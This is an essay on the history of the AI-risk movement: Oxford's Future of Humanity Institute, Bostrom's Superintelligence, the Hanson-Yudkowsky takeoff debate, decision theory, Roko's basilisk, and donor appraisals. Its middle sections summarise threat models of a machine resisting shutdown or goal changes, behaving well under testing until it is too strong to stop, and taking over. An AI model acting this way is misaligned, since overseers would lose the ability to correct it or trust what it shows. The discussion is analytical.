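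The calculation also assumes that if humanity survives the present danger, it will last the full billion years. If every century instead brought a 10% chance of extinction, those who survived this one could expect about ten more. With a billion people alive at a time, that is 10¹⁰ lives, and the same small reduction in this century's risk would save only 100 lives in expectation. To get anything like a hundred million, one has to believe that the danger will soon fall almost to zero and stay there. Bostrom did suggest in 2002 that humanity was approaching a critical phase, and he may have been right, but the calculation is not evidence for it.

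### Three researchers and a founding gift

Money for such a subject was hard to find, because academic funders prefer established fields. In 2005 James Martin, who had made his fortune in information technology and written many books about the future, gave Oxford more than £70 million, then the largest gift in the university's history. The journalist Tom Ough (2025), in *The Anti-Catastrophe League*, repeats a story that the university seated Bostrom next to Martin at a donors' dinner, but Bostrom says there was no single turning point. A small part of the gift paid for a few people to work at FHI for three years.

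One of Bostrom's first hires was Anders Sandberg, a Swedish neuroscientist he knew from the extropians list. Sandberg's *Future of Humanity Institute 2005-2024* (2024) is the fullest account of FHI's history, though he warns that it is neither unbiased nor complete. At first the institute had only three salaried researchers besides its director. Its first major project, funded by the European Union from 2006 to 2008, was about the ethics of human enhancement, particularly of memory and thinking. FHI started the blog Overcoming Bias in November 2006.

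In 2008 FHI held a conference on global catastrophic risks, and Oxford University Press published *Global Catastrophic Risks*. The book included Yudkowsky's chapter describing the machine that covers everything with tiny smiling faces. He also spoke at the conference, where AI was one topic among several. Among the participants who filled in a survey, the median estimate was a 19% chance of human extinction by 2100, with a 5% chance of extinction caused by superintelligent AI. The respondents had chosen to attend a conference on catastrophe, so their guesses are better evidence of what the group believed than of the actual risk.

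FHI's researchers also looked for ways to reason about disasters that had never happened. Ord, Sandberg and Rafaela Hillerbrand pointed out in 2010 that when experts calculate a very small risk, their calculation may be wrong. Suppose physicists calculate that a particle accelerator has one chance in a billion of destroying the Earth. Suppose also that there is one chance in a thousand that their theory is mistaken, and that if it is, the chance of disaster is one in ten thousand. The possibility of a mistake then adds a risk of one in ten million, a hundred times the physicists' figure.

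In 2019 Andrew Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Michael Bonsall used the age of the human species to set an upper limit on the risk of extinction from natural causes such as asteroids and supervolcanoes. Humans have existed for at least 200,000 years. If the natural risk of extinction were 1 in 87,000 each year, they would have had only about a one in ten chance of surviving that long, so the yearly risk is probably lower. This shows only that natural risks are small, though Sandberg considers it a strong case that human activity is the greater danger. The method cannot be used to estimate the risk from AI, which has no comparable history.

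Sandberg also lists the institute's funding up to 2016. The Martin School, which Martin's gift had created, provided £1.3 million between 2006 and 2012 and then £1.2 million for a programme on future technology. Amlin, a reinsurance company, paid £0.9 million between 2013 and 2016, and private individuals gave somewhat less. Sandberg estimates that about 60% of FHI's funding came from the Martin School, 20% from Amlin and 20% from private donors. These shares seem incomplete, since his list omits the European enhancement project and the $1.8 million that FHI researchers won from the Future of Life Institute in 2015.

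He says staff sometimes had to work on less relevant topics "just to pay the bills" and to fit in with the academics around them. Between November 2005 and July 2007 FHI produced 40 journal papers and 43 other articles and chapters, and he concedes that a fair amount of this may have been done to satisfy grants. Amlin, a non-academic funder, also drew the staff away from their main interests. It wanted to know whether insurers were creating a shared danger by all relying on the same few mathematical models of catastrophe. FHI worked on this for several years, but Sandberg calls it "not a natural fit". It is hard to say how much of the early work was a distraction, because Bostrom and Sandberg were transhumanists and would probably have studied human enhancement without a grant.

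### *Superintelligence*

Bostrom began a book on existential risk in 2009, and its chapter on AI kept growing. In January 2011 FHI held its first conference specifically about AI. Demis Hassabis, who had recently co-founded the AI company DeepMind, spoke there, and Bostrom's early manuscript circulated among the participants. FHI then hired two researchers to work on technical AI safety, Stuart Armstrong in 2011 and Daniel Dewey in 2012. It was ending its work on enhancement because staff now expected enhancement to matter much less than AI in the coming years. The AI chapter became *Superintelligence*, which Oxford University Press published in 2014.

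Bostrom argued in the book that almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any final goal, meaning a goal pursued for its own sake. He called this the orthogonality thesis. By intelligence he meant skill at predicting, planning and finding means to an end, which a machine could have whatever its ends were. A superintelligence might, for example, care only about counting the grains of sand on a beach. An opponent could reply that such a capable mind would discover what is truly good and pursue it, as Yudkowsky had believed in 1998. Bostrom answered that a machine might know every moral truth and still have no motive to act on it. This is hard to refute, but the thesis is only about which minds are possible, not which goals engineers are likely to produce.

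His other main claim, the instrumental convergence thesis, is that machines with very different final goals would have reasons to do many of the same things. Take a machine that is meant to make as many paperclips as possible, an example Bostrom had used since 2003. It will make more if nobody switches it off or changes its goal, and if it becomes more intelligent, invents better technology and acquires more matter and energy. The same things would help a machine meant to prove theorems. Either machine could therefore end up competing with people for the resources people need to live, without any hostility towards them. The AI researcher Steve Omohundro had made a similar argument in 2008.

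Bostrom argued that giving a machine a more modest goal, such as making exactly a million paperclips, might not make it safe. The machine could never be completely certain it had made a million, so it might keep using resources to count them again. This argument assumes a machine that tries to maximize its probability of success. It has less force against one that stops once it is confident enough.

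Bostrom also returned to the question of speed. He expressed the rate at which a machine's intelligence grows as a fraction:

rate of improvement = optimisation power ÷ recalcitrance.

Optimisation power is the amount of skilled effort spent improving the machine, and recalcitrance is how hard the machine is to improve. Once the machine does most of this work itself, each improvement raises optimisation power, and growth can become explosive unless recalcitrance rises too. Hanson had asked in 1998 whether recalcitrance would rise, and Bostrom had no measurements to answer the question. He still expected a takeoff, if it came, to be fast. The leading machine might then become powerful enough to take over the world. Testing it beforehand might not help, because a machine with bad goals would have a reason to behave well until it was too strong to stop, a problem Bostrom called the "treacherous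 turn".

Much of this came from the forums. In the 1998 debate, Bostrom imagined a superintelligence whose only goal was to turn the universe into park benches. Yudkowsky's machine that freezes people's faces into smiles reappears in the book, and Bostrom discusses Coherent Extrapolated Volition at length as a possible goal for a superintelligence. Sandberg says FHI "formalized many discussions in the nascent AI safety community", citing orthogonality and instrumental convergence as examples. Bostrom's own contribution was to define the terms, arrange the arguments systematically and publish them with a university press, so that academics and executives who would never have searched a mailing list could read and cite them.

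The book became a bestseller. Elon Musk and Bill Gates praised it, and Sam Altman, who then ran the start-up investor Y Combinator, called it the best thing he had seen on AI risk. In October 2015 Bostrom spoke at the United Nations. Sandberg says Bostrom addressed the General Assembly, whereas Ough says he briefed a committee.

One of the more serious criticisms came from Eric Drexler, who had joined FHI in 2011. His *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019) argued that most useful work does not require a machine with goals of its own. A company could use one system to translate documents and another to design circuits, and neither would have any reason to seize resources. Drexler thought engineers and businesses would prefer such services. Bostrom's two theses could both be true and matter little if nobody built the kind of machine they describe. AI companies have since built many services,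 but also agents that pursue goals over many steps.

### Growth and closure

FHI reached about 40 staff in the years just before the pandemic. Open Philanthropy had become its most important funder, and the staff began to work on biological risks and on how governments might manage AI. In 2020 the Faculty of Philosophy, to which the institute belonged, stopped it from hiring or raising money. In late 2023 the faculty announced that it would not renew the remaining contracts, and the institute closed on 16 April 2024.

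Sandberg describes FHI's last years as a "gradual suffocation by Faculty bureaucracy". Staff had a joke unit of work, "the Oxford", equal to reading and writing 308 emails, the number it took to get one small grant into FHI's account after the funder and the university had both approved it. A large part of the biggest Open Philanthropy grant remained unspent because FHI could not hire people. But Sandberg also blames the institute, saying that it put too little effort into relations with the faculty, misjudged several messages to other parts of the university, and did not organise itself properly as it grew.

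*Looking Back at the Future of Humanity Institute*, an article by Ough, describes the faculty's complaints in more detail. Most were minor. Staff used Gmail instead of the university's email system and travelled without filling in risk assessments. FHI once bought a SIM card for a guest and forgot to cancel it, so the faculty had to pay the bill. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a former manager, wrote that the institute "constantly incurred heavy costs for being uncooperative". In August 2021 Owen Cotton-Barratt, who had created FHI's programme for young researchers, resigned. In a letter to Bostrom, he criticised him for delegating badly and putting his own research before FHI's relationship with the university. FHI's staff were dismayed when the letter reached the faculty.

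The faculty also wanted articles in prestigious philosophy journals, while FHI wanted ideas that might change the world. FHI employed more non-philosophers than philosophers and had grown larger than the faculty that housed it. Staff told Ough that Oxford reacted badly when FHI asked Open Philanthropy to press the university's vice-chancellor for more independence. The Global Priorities Institute, another Oxford institute with similar interests, managed to work with the same faculty and outlasted FHI, so FHI's subject alone does not explain its closure. Ough describes the Global Priorities Institute as less eccentric and easier for academics to understand.

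Ough is an outsider, but his account relies mainly on FHI's staff. The faculty's chair declined to comment, and the university sent him only its general statement on the closure, which says that it regularly reviews how it organises research. The faculty's reasons for the freeze are therefore largely unknown. The magazine that published his article has also received money from Open Philanthropy.

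Sandberg's account of the final years omits an episode that began in January 2023, when Bostrom learned that Émile Torres, a former supporter of longtermism turned critic, had found a message Bostrom had sent in 1996 in the extropians archive. (Longtermism is the view that improving the far future is a moral priority of our time.) In the message, Bostrom had written that black people were less intelligent than white people, and had used a racial slur while describing how others would take the remark. He published the message himself with an apology that called it disgusting, and added that he was not an expert on whether genes contribute to differences in cognitive ability between groups. Torres and others took the message and the apology as evidence that eugenics lay behind longtermism. Some FHI staff found the apology insensitive.

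The university suspended Bostrom while it investigated, and he could not contact his colleagues. In August 2023 it told him that it did not consider him a racist and believed his apology was sincere. According to Bostrom, the university later said that it was closing FHI because it lacked the capacity to manage the institute, and that the email had nothing to do with the decision. Oxford has not contradicted him. The hiring freeze began more than two years before the email came to light, so the email cannot have caused it. But the email damaged FHI's reputation and led to its director's absence for months while staff were trying to save the institute, so it may well have made a rescue harder.

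### The Cambridge centre

Huw Price, Martin Rees and Jaan Tallinn founded Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, which was announced in 2012. Price was a professor of philosophy known for his work on time and physics. Rees was Britain's Astronomer Royal and a former president of the Royal Society, the national academy of sciences. He had warned in *Our Final Century* (2003) that civilisation had no better than an even chance of reaching 2100 without a serious setback. Tallinn had helped to create Skype and became interested in the subject through Yudkowsky's writing. Price met him in Copenhagen in 2011, when they shared a taxi and Tallinn told him that in his pessimistic moments he thought he was more likely to die from an AI accident than from cancer or heart disease.

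The centre nevertheless had close links with FHI. Ó hÉigeartaigh, who had been running FHI's administration, helped to set it up and became its first executive director. Sandberg calls the two "sibling institutes" and says Ó hÉigeartaigh used to work on the bus between the two cities. In 2016 both universities took part in a new Centre for the Future of Intelligence, funded by a £10 million grant from the Leverhulme Trust, a British research charity.

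Bostrom built FHI around a few unusual thinkers, several of whom he knew from the extropians list, and tried to protect them from ordinary academic life. Sandberg says the institute gave little weight to credentials or mainstream acceptance. The Cambridge founders wanted that acceptance from the start and recruited well-known scientists as advisers. They said openly that they hoped to use some of Cambridge's scientific reputation to help ensure that humanity had a long-term future.

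## Online forums as a place where knowledge was made

Hanson and Yudkowsky were the main writers of Overcoming Bias, a blog about how people reason and where they go wrong, which FHI started in November 2006. In 2009 Yudkowsky's posts provided the first material for a second site, LessWrong, where any member could publish. People who used the two sites to study and practise better reasoning came to call themselves the rationalist community. They worked out much of the theory of AI risk in blog posts and comments.

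Yudkowsky wanted such a community because he thought ordinary human reasoning was too unreliable for designing a superintelligence. Engineers usually learn from failure, and when a bridge falls down, they build the next one differently. But he had warned in *Creating Friendly AI* that humanity might get only one attempt at superintelligence, so people would have to work out the right design in advance. He set out to train better reasoners first.

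People trained to avoid every known error of reasoning may still lack the evidence to answer a question. It is also hard to tell whether this training improved anyone's predictions about superintelligence, because no superintelligence exists yet to check them against.

### Posts, votes and a shared vocabulary

Yudkowsky posted almost daily for much of 2006 to 2009, about subjects including probability, language, quantum mechanics, ethics and AI. Readers call these several hundred posts the Sequences, because the later ones build on the earlier ones. One lesson is that beliefs should "pay rent" by telling people what to expect. Suppose two people argue about whether a tree falling in an empty forest makes a sound. If they agree about what a tape recorder left there would pick up, they expect the same things and disagree only about the word "sound".

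On LessWrong, members voted posts and comments up or down, and each writer's votes were added up into a score called karma. The software hid comments with very low scores from normal view. Voting was much faster than peer review, in which a journal editor can choose specialists to judge a paper before it is published, and it drew on many more readers. But votes measure what readers like, so a weak argument for a popular opinion can do well.

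Writers who used an earlier argument linked to the original post, much as scholars cite papers. Phrases from the posts became a common vocabulary that let members move quickly to the point in dispute. "Inferential distance", for instance, means the number of steps a listener must understand before a conclusion makes sense. Readers could follow a link to an argument, but they could not tell from the link whether anyone competent had checked it. Regular members often told newcomers to read the Sequences before joining in. This kept discussions from starting over, but it also discouraged people who did not want to read hundreds of posts by one man.

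*The perils of AI safety's insularity*, an article in the online AI publication Transformer, reports that many prominent safety researchers credit Yudkowsky's writing with drawing them into the field. The writing they credit includes his long Harry Potter story, in which Harry has learned the methods of rationality.

### Hanson and Yudkowsky on takeoff

In November and December 2008, Hanson and Yudkowsky used Overcoming Bias to debate how suddenly advanced AI would arrive. They replied to each other in posts, and readers added comments.

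Hanson began by imagining a company that spends years secretly developing a set of tools, each of which helps to improve the others, then suddenly enters the market and takes over much of the world economy. He expected readers to find this plan absurd, and asked why they should find the same story more believable about an AI project. His real-life example was Douglas Engelbart, whose Californian laboratory developed the computer mouse in the 1960s. Engelbart wanted his staff to use each new tool to build better ones. The tools were excellent and other people copied them, but the laboratory never got far ahead of the rest of the world.

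Yudkowsky answered that Engelbart's tools had not improved the engineers' brains, which did the hardest part of the work. A better text editor saves a programmer time but doesn't make the programmer more inventive. By contrast, an AI that could redesign its own way of thinking would improve the thing that was making the improvements.

Yudkowsky took his main evidence from human evolution. A human brain is three or four times the size of a chimpanzee's but has much the same parts. Natural selection produced the difference in a few million years, and that difference was enough to take people to the Moon. If fairly small changes to a brain can have such large effects, he argued, a machine that changes its own design might advance very fast. The comparison supports him only if better brains account for most of the human advantage. Hanson gave much of the credit to culture, which lets people build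 up useful knowledge over generations, and a single new machine would not have a culture of its own.

Yudkowsky also compared a takeoff to a nuclear chain reaction. Each atom that splits in a pile of uranium releases neutrons, which may split other atoms. If every 10,000 splits cause 9,994 more, the reaction dies away. In the first reactor, in 1942, the figure was about 10,006, a multiplication factor of 1.0006. The number of rounds such a reaction needs to double is

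ln 2 ÷ ln 1.0006 ≈ 1,155,

and because the rounds are very short, it doubled about every two minutes. A tiny change in the factor therefore decides whether anything dramatic happens. The analogy shows how abruptly a process can begin to run away, but nobody had measured the corresponding factor for a machine that improves itself. Hanson's objection of 1998, that each improvement might be harder than the last, amounts to saying that the factor could be below one.

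Hanson also expected fast change. By his rough figures, the human economy doubled every 250,000 years when people lived by hunting and gathering, every 900 years once they farmed, and every 15 years after the Industrial Revolution. Growth sped up by a factor of about 280 with farming and 60 with industry. Another jump in that range would make the economy double every few weeks or months. But he expected many firms and countries to share in the growth, as they had after the Industrial Revolution, while Yudkowsky thought a single project might overtake everyone else combined.

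Hanson and Yudkowsky disagreed partly about what makes a mind capable. Hanson thought that intelligence consists largely of a great many separate pieces of knowledge, which take a long time to collect and which developers can buy, sell and copy, so no project would get far ahead by itself. Yudkowsky put more weight on a few deep insights into how to think, which one team could discover and keep to itself. If one project will overtake the world, the goals its programmers give the machine matter more than almost anything else, but laws and markets will have much more influence if thousands of organisations advance together.

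Hanson and Yudkowsky also disagreed about how to argue. Hanson trusted concepts that economists had already tested on many past cases, and he complained that Yudkowsky's notion of self-improvement had not been tested this way. Yudkowsky replied that past trends are a poor guide when their causes change, and that minds had never been able to rewrite themselves. Both positions are reasonable, so neither man could settle the argument by citing history.

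The debate's outcome was awkward for a blog about rationality. Both men knew the mathematician Robert Aumann's 1976 theorem that two perfectly rational people who start from the same assumptions cannot go on disagreeing once each knows the other's opinion. They had discussed its implications on the blog, yet weeks of careful argument brought them little closer. Nobody meets the theorem's conditions exactly, so their disagreement does not show that either was irrational, but it does suggest that training in reasoning could not replace the missing evidence.

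MIRI published Yudkowsky and Hanson's exchange as a book in 2013. Four years later, DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero learned the board game Go solely by playing against itself, and within three days it was stronger than the program that had beaten one of the world's best players. Yudkowsky took this as evidence that a simple design could quickly surpass accumulated human knowledge. Hanson replied that success at one narrow task was weak evidence about general intelligence.

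### From a blog post to a philosophy journal

The forums made more progress in decision theory, the study of how a rational agent should choose. Much of the discussion started from Newcomb's problem, a puzzle that philosophers have argued about since 1969. A very reliable predictor offers you two boxes, a transparent one containing $1,000 and a closed one. You may take the closed box alone or both boxes. The predictor has already put $1 million in the closed box if it foresaw that you would take only that box, or left it empty if it foresaw that you would take both.

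Causal decision theory, which many philosophers accept, recommends the act with the best effects. Your choice cannot change what is already in the closed box, and whatever that is, taking both gets you $1,000 more. But the people who take both usually leave poorer. If the predictor is right 99% of the time, the average winnings are

closed box only: 0.99 × $1,000,000 = $990,000

both boxes: 0.99 × $1,000 + 0.01 × $1,001,000 = $11,000.

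Under a rival theory, evidential decision theory, the right act is the one that would be the best news about your situation, so you should take one box. The theory has odd implications in other cases. Suppose a gene causes both a throat disease and a fondness for chewing gum, while gum itself is harmless. Chewing gum would be bad news, so the theory seems to imply that you should avoid it, although avoiding it would not protect you.

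In 2009 Yudkowsky proposed on LessWrong that an agent should choose as if it were determining the output of its decision procedure everywhere that procedure runs. To predict you so well, the predictor must in effect have run your decision procedure in advance. If the procedure picks one box, it does so both in the prediction and in the room, and you get the million. The gene does not depend on your decision procedure, so you may chew the gum. Yudkowsky cared about the puzzle because people can copy and inspect a computer program, so an AI might often meet others who can predict it accurately.

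Readers criticised the idea in the comments and suggested changes. Wei Dai, a computer engineer, proposed a variant that August. The discussion led to a workshop on decision theory and then to a specialist mailing list. In 2010 the Singularity Institute published Yudkowsky's paper *Timeless Decision Theory* without journal review.

Academic philosophers were harder to convince. Yudkowsky and Soares wrote a later version called functional decision theory, and a philosophy journal rejected their paper. One referee, Wolfgang Schwarz, posted his objections online in 2018, which was unusual. He gave the example of a man who is blackmailed over a secret, when exposure would harm him more than paying. Under functional decision theory he should refuse, because blackmailers leave alone the people they expect to refuse. Schwarz thought this confused two questions. It may be useful to be known as someone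 who never pays, but once the threat has arrived, this man will be worse off if he refuses. Defenders answer that someone who follows the theory will rarely receive such a threat. Both sides agree that people who follow the theory tend to end up better off, but they disagree about whether that makes their choices rational.

In 2020 the *Journal of Philosophy*, one of the discipline's leading journals, published a paper by Soares and the philosopher Benjamin Levinstein that defends functional decision theory. The idea had taken about eleven years to get from a blog to a journal. Blog commenters had helped develop it in weeks, but nearly all of them thought the project was worthwhile. The journal's referees made Soares and Levinstein respond to people who doubted that it was.

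### The post that Yudkowsky deleted

In July 2010 a LessWrong member called Roko applied similar reasoning to a future superintelligence that wants to help humanity. Every day before it exists, people die whom it could have saved, so it would want people in the past to have built it sooner. It might therefore punish those who knew this and did too little to help, because people who expected the punishment would have worked harder. The AI could not change the past, but people in 2010 might be influenced by a prediction of what it would do, as the predictor's forecast matters in Newcomb's problem. On this argument, the post endangered readers who would have been safe if they had never thought of the idea. The idea became known as Roko's basilisk, after a mythical reptile that kills anyone who looks at it.

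Yudkowsky replied angrily, deleted the post and its comments, and banned the subject from the site for several years. He later wrote that he had never thought the argument was correct. He was shocked that someone who believed they had found a reason for future AIs to torture people had immediately made it public. He also worried that a better version of the argument might exist.

The argument has serious flaws. By the time the AI exists, the past is fixed, so it gains nothing by punishing anyone. Yudkowsky's own decision theory also recommends ignoring such threats, since the AI has no reason to threaten someone who ignores them. Commenters could have pointed this out, but the deletion removed the refutations along with the post. Copies circulated elsewhere, and many people concluded that the leaders of LessWrong believed the argument and were afraid of it. In 2014 the online magazine *Slate*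 told the story to a much larger audience. The religious-studies scholar Beth Singler later studied the basilisk, which *Existential Conversations with Large Language Models* (2024) counts among LessWrong's "implicitly religious thought experiments" about AI.

A forum needs the power to remove some things, such as instructions for making a pathogen. But here one man removed the post for reasons he would not fully explain, on a site founded to reason in public, and he drew far more attention to the idea than the post would have attracted by itself.

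### What the members feared

The community's surveys give some idea of what ordinary members believed. Scott Alexander, one of LessWrong's most popular writers, ran the 2011, 2012 and 2013 surveys, which received roughly 1,100, 1,200 and 1,600 responses. He asked which disaster was most likely to kill more than 90% of humanity before 2100. An engineered pandemic was the most common answer in all three years. Around one answer in six or seven was unfriendly AI, close to the shares for nuclear war and environmental collapse.

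AI did not rank first in the survey, even though the site's founder was one of the leading people warning about its dangers. But the question was not quite about existential risk, because a pandemic that killed 95% of people might leave enough survivors to rebuild. A member could choose the pandemic and still consider AI the greatest threat to humanity's future. The respondents were also volunteers, and the most committed members may have been the most likely to answer.

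Longterm Wiki, an online reference compiled from other sources, lists more than 3,000 survey responses for 2016 and 558 for 2023. The fall probably exaggerates any decline in the community, because the 2016 survey also targeted former members who had moved to other blogs. The wiki also reports that about 31% of respondents to a 2014 survey of effective altruists had come to the movement through LessWrong. Effective altruists use evidence and calculation to decide how money and careers can do the most good, and their forum later became another place to publish on AI risk.

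### An epistemic community

An epistemic community is a network of people who share values, methods and standards for what counts as knowledge, and whose claims inform policy. Political scientists have used the term for the nuclear strategists whose ideas influenced the 1972 treaty limiting missile defences. *Activism by the AI Community* (Belfield, 2020) quotes a stricter definition, which requires "professionals with recognised expertise and competence in a particular domain". Most contributors to LessWrong in 2009 would not have met that definition, because few people outside the site recognised superintelligence as a field of expertise.

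Belfield, who worked at the Cambridge centre for existential risk, also lists conditions under which such communities tend to influence policy. These include an uncertain and prominent issue, and a community that is united, credible and in touch with decision-makers before the terms of debate are fixed. He applies the list to AI researchers in general. The forum writers were united early but gained access to decision-makers only later, as members took jobs in companies, universities and government. Paul Christiano, for instance, discussed decision theory on LessWrong as a young man. Transformer's article later described him as head of safety at the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation.

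Shazeda Ahmed and four colleagues then at Princeton examined this network in *Field-building and the Epistemic Culture of AI Safety* (2024). The paper appeared in *Ideologies of AI and the consolidation of power*, a special issue of the online journal *First Monday*. They argued that overlapping groups interested in effective altruism, longtermism and existential risk had merged into a single "AI safety epistemic community". By their definition, such a community needs only shared values and methods of producing knowledge, so a group can qualify before outsiders accept its expertise.

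Ahmed and her colleagues studied four ways the community recruits people and produces knowledge: online forums together with career advice, forecasts about AI, research papers, and prize competitions. Their paper opens with an imaginary computer science student who joins a student group, reads Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, follows the online forums and chooses a career in AI safety. She builds language models at a technology company, and in her spare time she reads safety papers that members have posted to the same forums. No single step is unusual for a young scientist, but the researchers were concerned that one community had supplied the books, the advice and the research, so that each seemed to confirm the others.

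One prize competition shows how the four places connect. In 2022 the Future Fund, a grant-maker financed by the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, published forecasts about AI, including a 15% chance of a catastrophe from losing control of AI if people developed human-level AI by 2070. It offered $500,000 for an analysis that persuaded it to lower this figure to 7% or raise it to 35%. Entrants had to post their work, or a link to it, on LessWrong, the Effective Altruism Forum or the AI Alignment Forum, a more selective offshoot of LessWrong. When FTX went bankrupt, a notice on the Future Fund's announcement warned that the prizes would probably never be paid. Open Philanthropy ran a similar competition in 2023 and awarded $225,000 to six entries, according to the *Open Philanthropy AI Worldviews Contest* page.

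The Future Fund would have paid as much for a lower estimate of the danger as for a higher one, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that the community simply rewarded agreement. But an entrant had no obvious way to win by arguing that the question was misguided because such probabilities mean little without past cases to count.

In *AI Safety with Shazeda Ahmed*, an episode of the podcast Overthink, Ahmed described how the study began. The team started with projects the Future Fund had paid for, then asked what the people involved had studied, what they read and where they worked. This is a sensible way to start studying a network, but a group chosen by one donor will probably look more tightly connected than the whole field. The paper also says that it does not examine other AI communities in depth, so it can describe close ties but cannot show that they are closer than those among,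 say, specialists in AI ethics. In a companion project, which Princeton CITP, the university's technology policy centre, announced alongside the first, researchers asked people who work on alignment what their work involves.

Ahmed is a critic of AI safety as well as an observer of it. She had already raised the possibility in Ahmed (2023), *From Algorithmic Monoculture to Epistemic Monoculture?*, that AI safety was becoming an "epistemic monoculture", a field whose members share one set of assumptions and can therefore share one mistake. Jenna Burrell, the editor of the special issue, explained in Hendrix (2024), *Resisting AI and the Consolidation of Power*, that it had been hard to find a publisher for several of the papers and that the authors reviewed one another's work. Sympathetic colleagues therefore did some of the checking, much as they do on LessWrong, though this does not make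 Ahmed's findings wrong.

### How closed are the forums?

Anyone can read the forums, and LessWrong has published severe criticism of its own side, which is the simplest reply to the charge of insularity. GiveWell's appraisal of the Singularity Institute, for example, became one of the site's most highly rated posts. Hanson argued against Yudkowsky on the blog they shared. *Big Picture AI Safety* (2024), based on interviews with 17 specialists, found more opposition to the standard views than its interviewer had expected, including to the view that a takeover by misaligned AI is the main threat. The sample is too small to measure opinion in the field, but it does show that specialists disagree.

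Most of this disagreement is among people who already think that AI risk deserves a great deal of attention, so it only partly answers the charge. Someone who rejects that premise has little reason to take part. David Krueger, an AI professor at the University of Montreal, wrote on LessWrong in 2023 about why safety researchers outside universities avoid ordinary machine-learning conferences and journals. According to Transformer, they told him that everyone they wanted to talk to already worked with them, that they did not know how to write such papers, and that they were too busy.

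This has a drawback. Transformer also reports that researchers who study language processing complain about newcomers to mechanistic interpretability, the attempt to work out what the parts inside a neural network do. They say the newcomers pay so little attention to established journals and conferences that they sometimes reinvent existing methods. A referee who knew the older work could have pointed out the duplication.

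Publishing in journals would not solve everything, because peer review checks whether a paper is plausible and clear but seldom involves repeating the work. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (Navaie, 2026) examined ten alignment papers and found that nine discussed their limitations seriously, but none cited an independent replication, an outside audit or an external team's attempt to break its central claim. One person assessed all the papers, and with a sample of only ten, the true share that cite such checks could be as high as 28%. Even that would be low for research meant to prevent catastrophe.

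The best argument for the forums is their speed. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the safety organisation Apollo Research, told Transformer that even the fastest conferences take about three months to publish a paper, which he compared to three years in other fields. A forum post can receive detailed criticism the same day. This advantage is greatest when some readers know the subject and are willing to say that the author is wrong.

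### The forums in 2025 and 2026

LessWrong nearly faded away in the mid-2010s, when Yudkowsky, Alexander and other well-known writers published mostly elsewhere. A new team rebuilt the site in 2017 and opened the Alignment Forum in 2018. Anyone can read the Alignment Forum, but existing members decide who may post there. Applicants usually have to earn the members' trust first by writing good posts on LessWrong, and a job in alignment is not enough.

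Transformer describes LessWrong in 2025 as the usual gathering place for many alignment researchers, some of whom publish their results there first. Transformer's main funder, Coefficient Giving, which was called Open Philanthropy until that year, also pays for much of the research Transformer covers. The article nevertheless warns that the field has given up some of the checks that make people trust science. It finds that some of what established academics read on LessWrong still puts them off, even as safety research becomes popular in university departments.

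The forums still run competitions. *Lab leaks, black holes, and eggs* announced one in June 2026, asking for tools to help people investigate disputed questions, including the origin of COVID-19. It said that most investigations end in a document that suits one person and nobody else can easily check or extend, and it asked for analyses that would survive hostile scrutiny and that others could build on.

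Much of the work now takes place in companies and universities that hardly discussed the subject in 2009. *A World in which AI Evaluates AI*, a sociology paper presented in August 2026, mapped who writes AI safety papers with whom. It found that researchers with credentials in both academia and business link the two groups.

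## AI risk as a cause for donors, and GiveWell's appraisal of the Singularity Institute

The appraisal of the Singularity Institute that LessWrong's readers rated so highly came from GiveWell, which Holden Karnofsky and Elie Hassenfeld founded in 2007 to find charities whose results donors could check. They looked for programmes that were proven, cost-effective and able to expand. This method suits a charity that hands out mosquito nets, because researchers can compare malaria deaths in villages with and without nets. Nobody can make such a comparison for a charity that tries to prevent an AI catastrophe. If no catastrophe occurs, donors cannot tell whether the charity prevented it or there was never any danger.

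Karnofsky advised donors against the institute in 2010 and again in 2012. By 2017 he was running a grant-maker that recommended giving the institute $3.75 million. He and his colleagues published their reasons throughout, so readers can see which of his objections the institute answered and which he came to weigh differently.

### Choosing a cause before a charity

In effective altruism, a cause area is a problem that donors evaluate before they evaluate the charities working on it. Someone with $1,000 to give would first ask whether malaria, factory farming or AI risk deserves it, and only then compare charities. Open Philanthropy, which grew out of a GiveWell project called GiveWell Labs, argues that choosing the problem may be the most important step. It objects that many funders make this choice out of personal passion and become analytical only afterwards.

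Open Philanthropy's criteria are importance (how much is at stake), neglectedness (how little others are doing) and tractability (how much additional funding would help). AI risk meets these criteria more easily than GiveWell's original ones. An argument can show that a problem would be important if it were real, and a problem that most people find silly is almost certainly neglected. Tractability is harder to show because, as Campos and Schiff point out in *The AI Extreme Risk Mitigation Philanthropic Sector*, some of the dangers may appear only in the future, which leaves donors with little useful feedback on what works.

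The movement also took up AI risk because some of its early members already cared about it. Campos and Schiff trace effective altruism to a convergence of rationalism, altruism and concern for the future of civilisation, and say a group of Oxford academics coined the name in 2011. Karnofsky had been meeting people from this circle since 2007, including Michael Vassar, later the Singularity Institute's president, and the researcher Carl Shulman. They referred him to Bostrom's argument that reducing existential risk does the most good. He did not think of altruism as their central interest until about 2010, when LessWrong published an article advocating generous, effective giving and held an essay contest on efficient charity. People who worried about AI therefore belonged to the movement before it had a name, and did not have to win over an established group of donors to malaria charities.

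The two kinds of giving never fitted together comfortably. The journalist Ezra Klein, introducing *Ezra Klein Interviews Holden Karnofsky*, called them the "dual and sometimes warring impulses" of effective altruism and thought nobody represented both better than Karnofsky.

### "Hold" or "sell"

In June 2010 Karnofsky wrote a short blog post, GiveWell's *Singularity Summit* (2010), because readers kept asking him about the institute. He believed that AI carried enormous risks and benefits, and thought it a shame that many people laughed at the subject, but he did not consider the institute a good opportunity for donors.

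In the comments, Paul Crowley asked how even the best charity for people alive today could compete with a small reduction in existential risk. Karnofsky answered that this thought was very far from showing that donors should support existential-risk charities. He had discussed many proposals and was not convinced that any would improve humanity's chances more than ordinary good works do. It bothered him that the arguments would sound equally good whatever the facts about the world, the plan or the people carrying it out.

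Nick Beckstead, a philosopher who later worked at FHI, replied with a comparison to voting. In some swing states, one vote has about one chance in 10 million of deciding a presidential election, but it may still be worth casting. Suppose a donor has the same chance of reducing the risk of extinction by one percentage point. The expected reduction is

10⁻⁷ × 10⁻² = 10⁻⁹,

or one in a billion, and Beckstead believed that a lifetime of effective donations could achieve it. With about seven billion people then alive, that is worth seven lives. This is a modest return on a lifetime of giving, and GiveWell's health charities could probably have beaten it. To make AI risk the better choice, a donor would have to expect a larger effect or count future generations, as Bostrom did.

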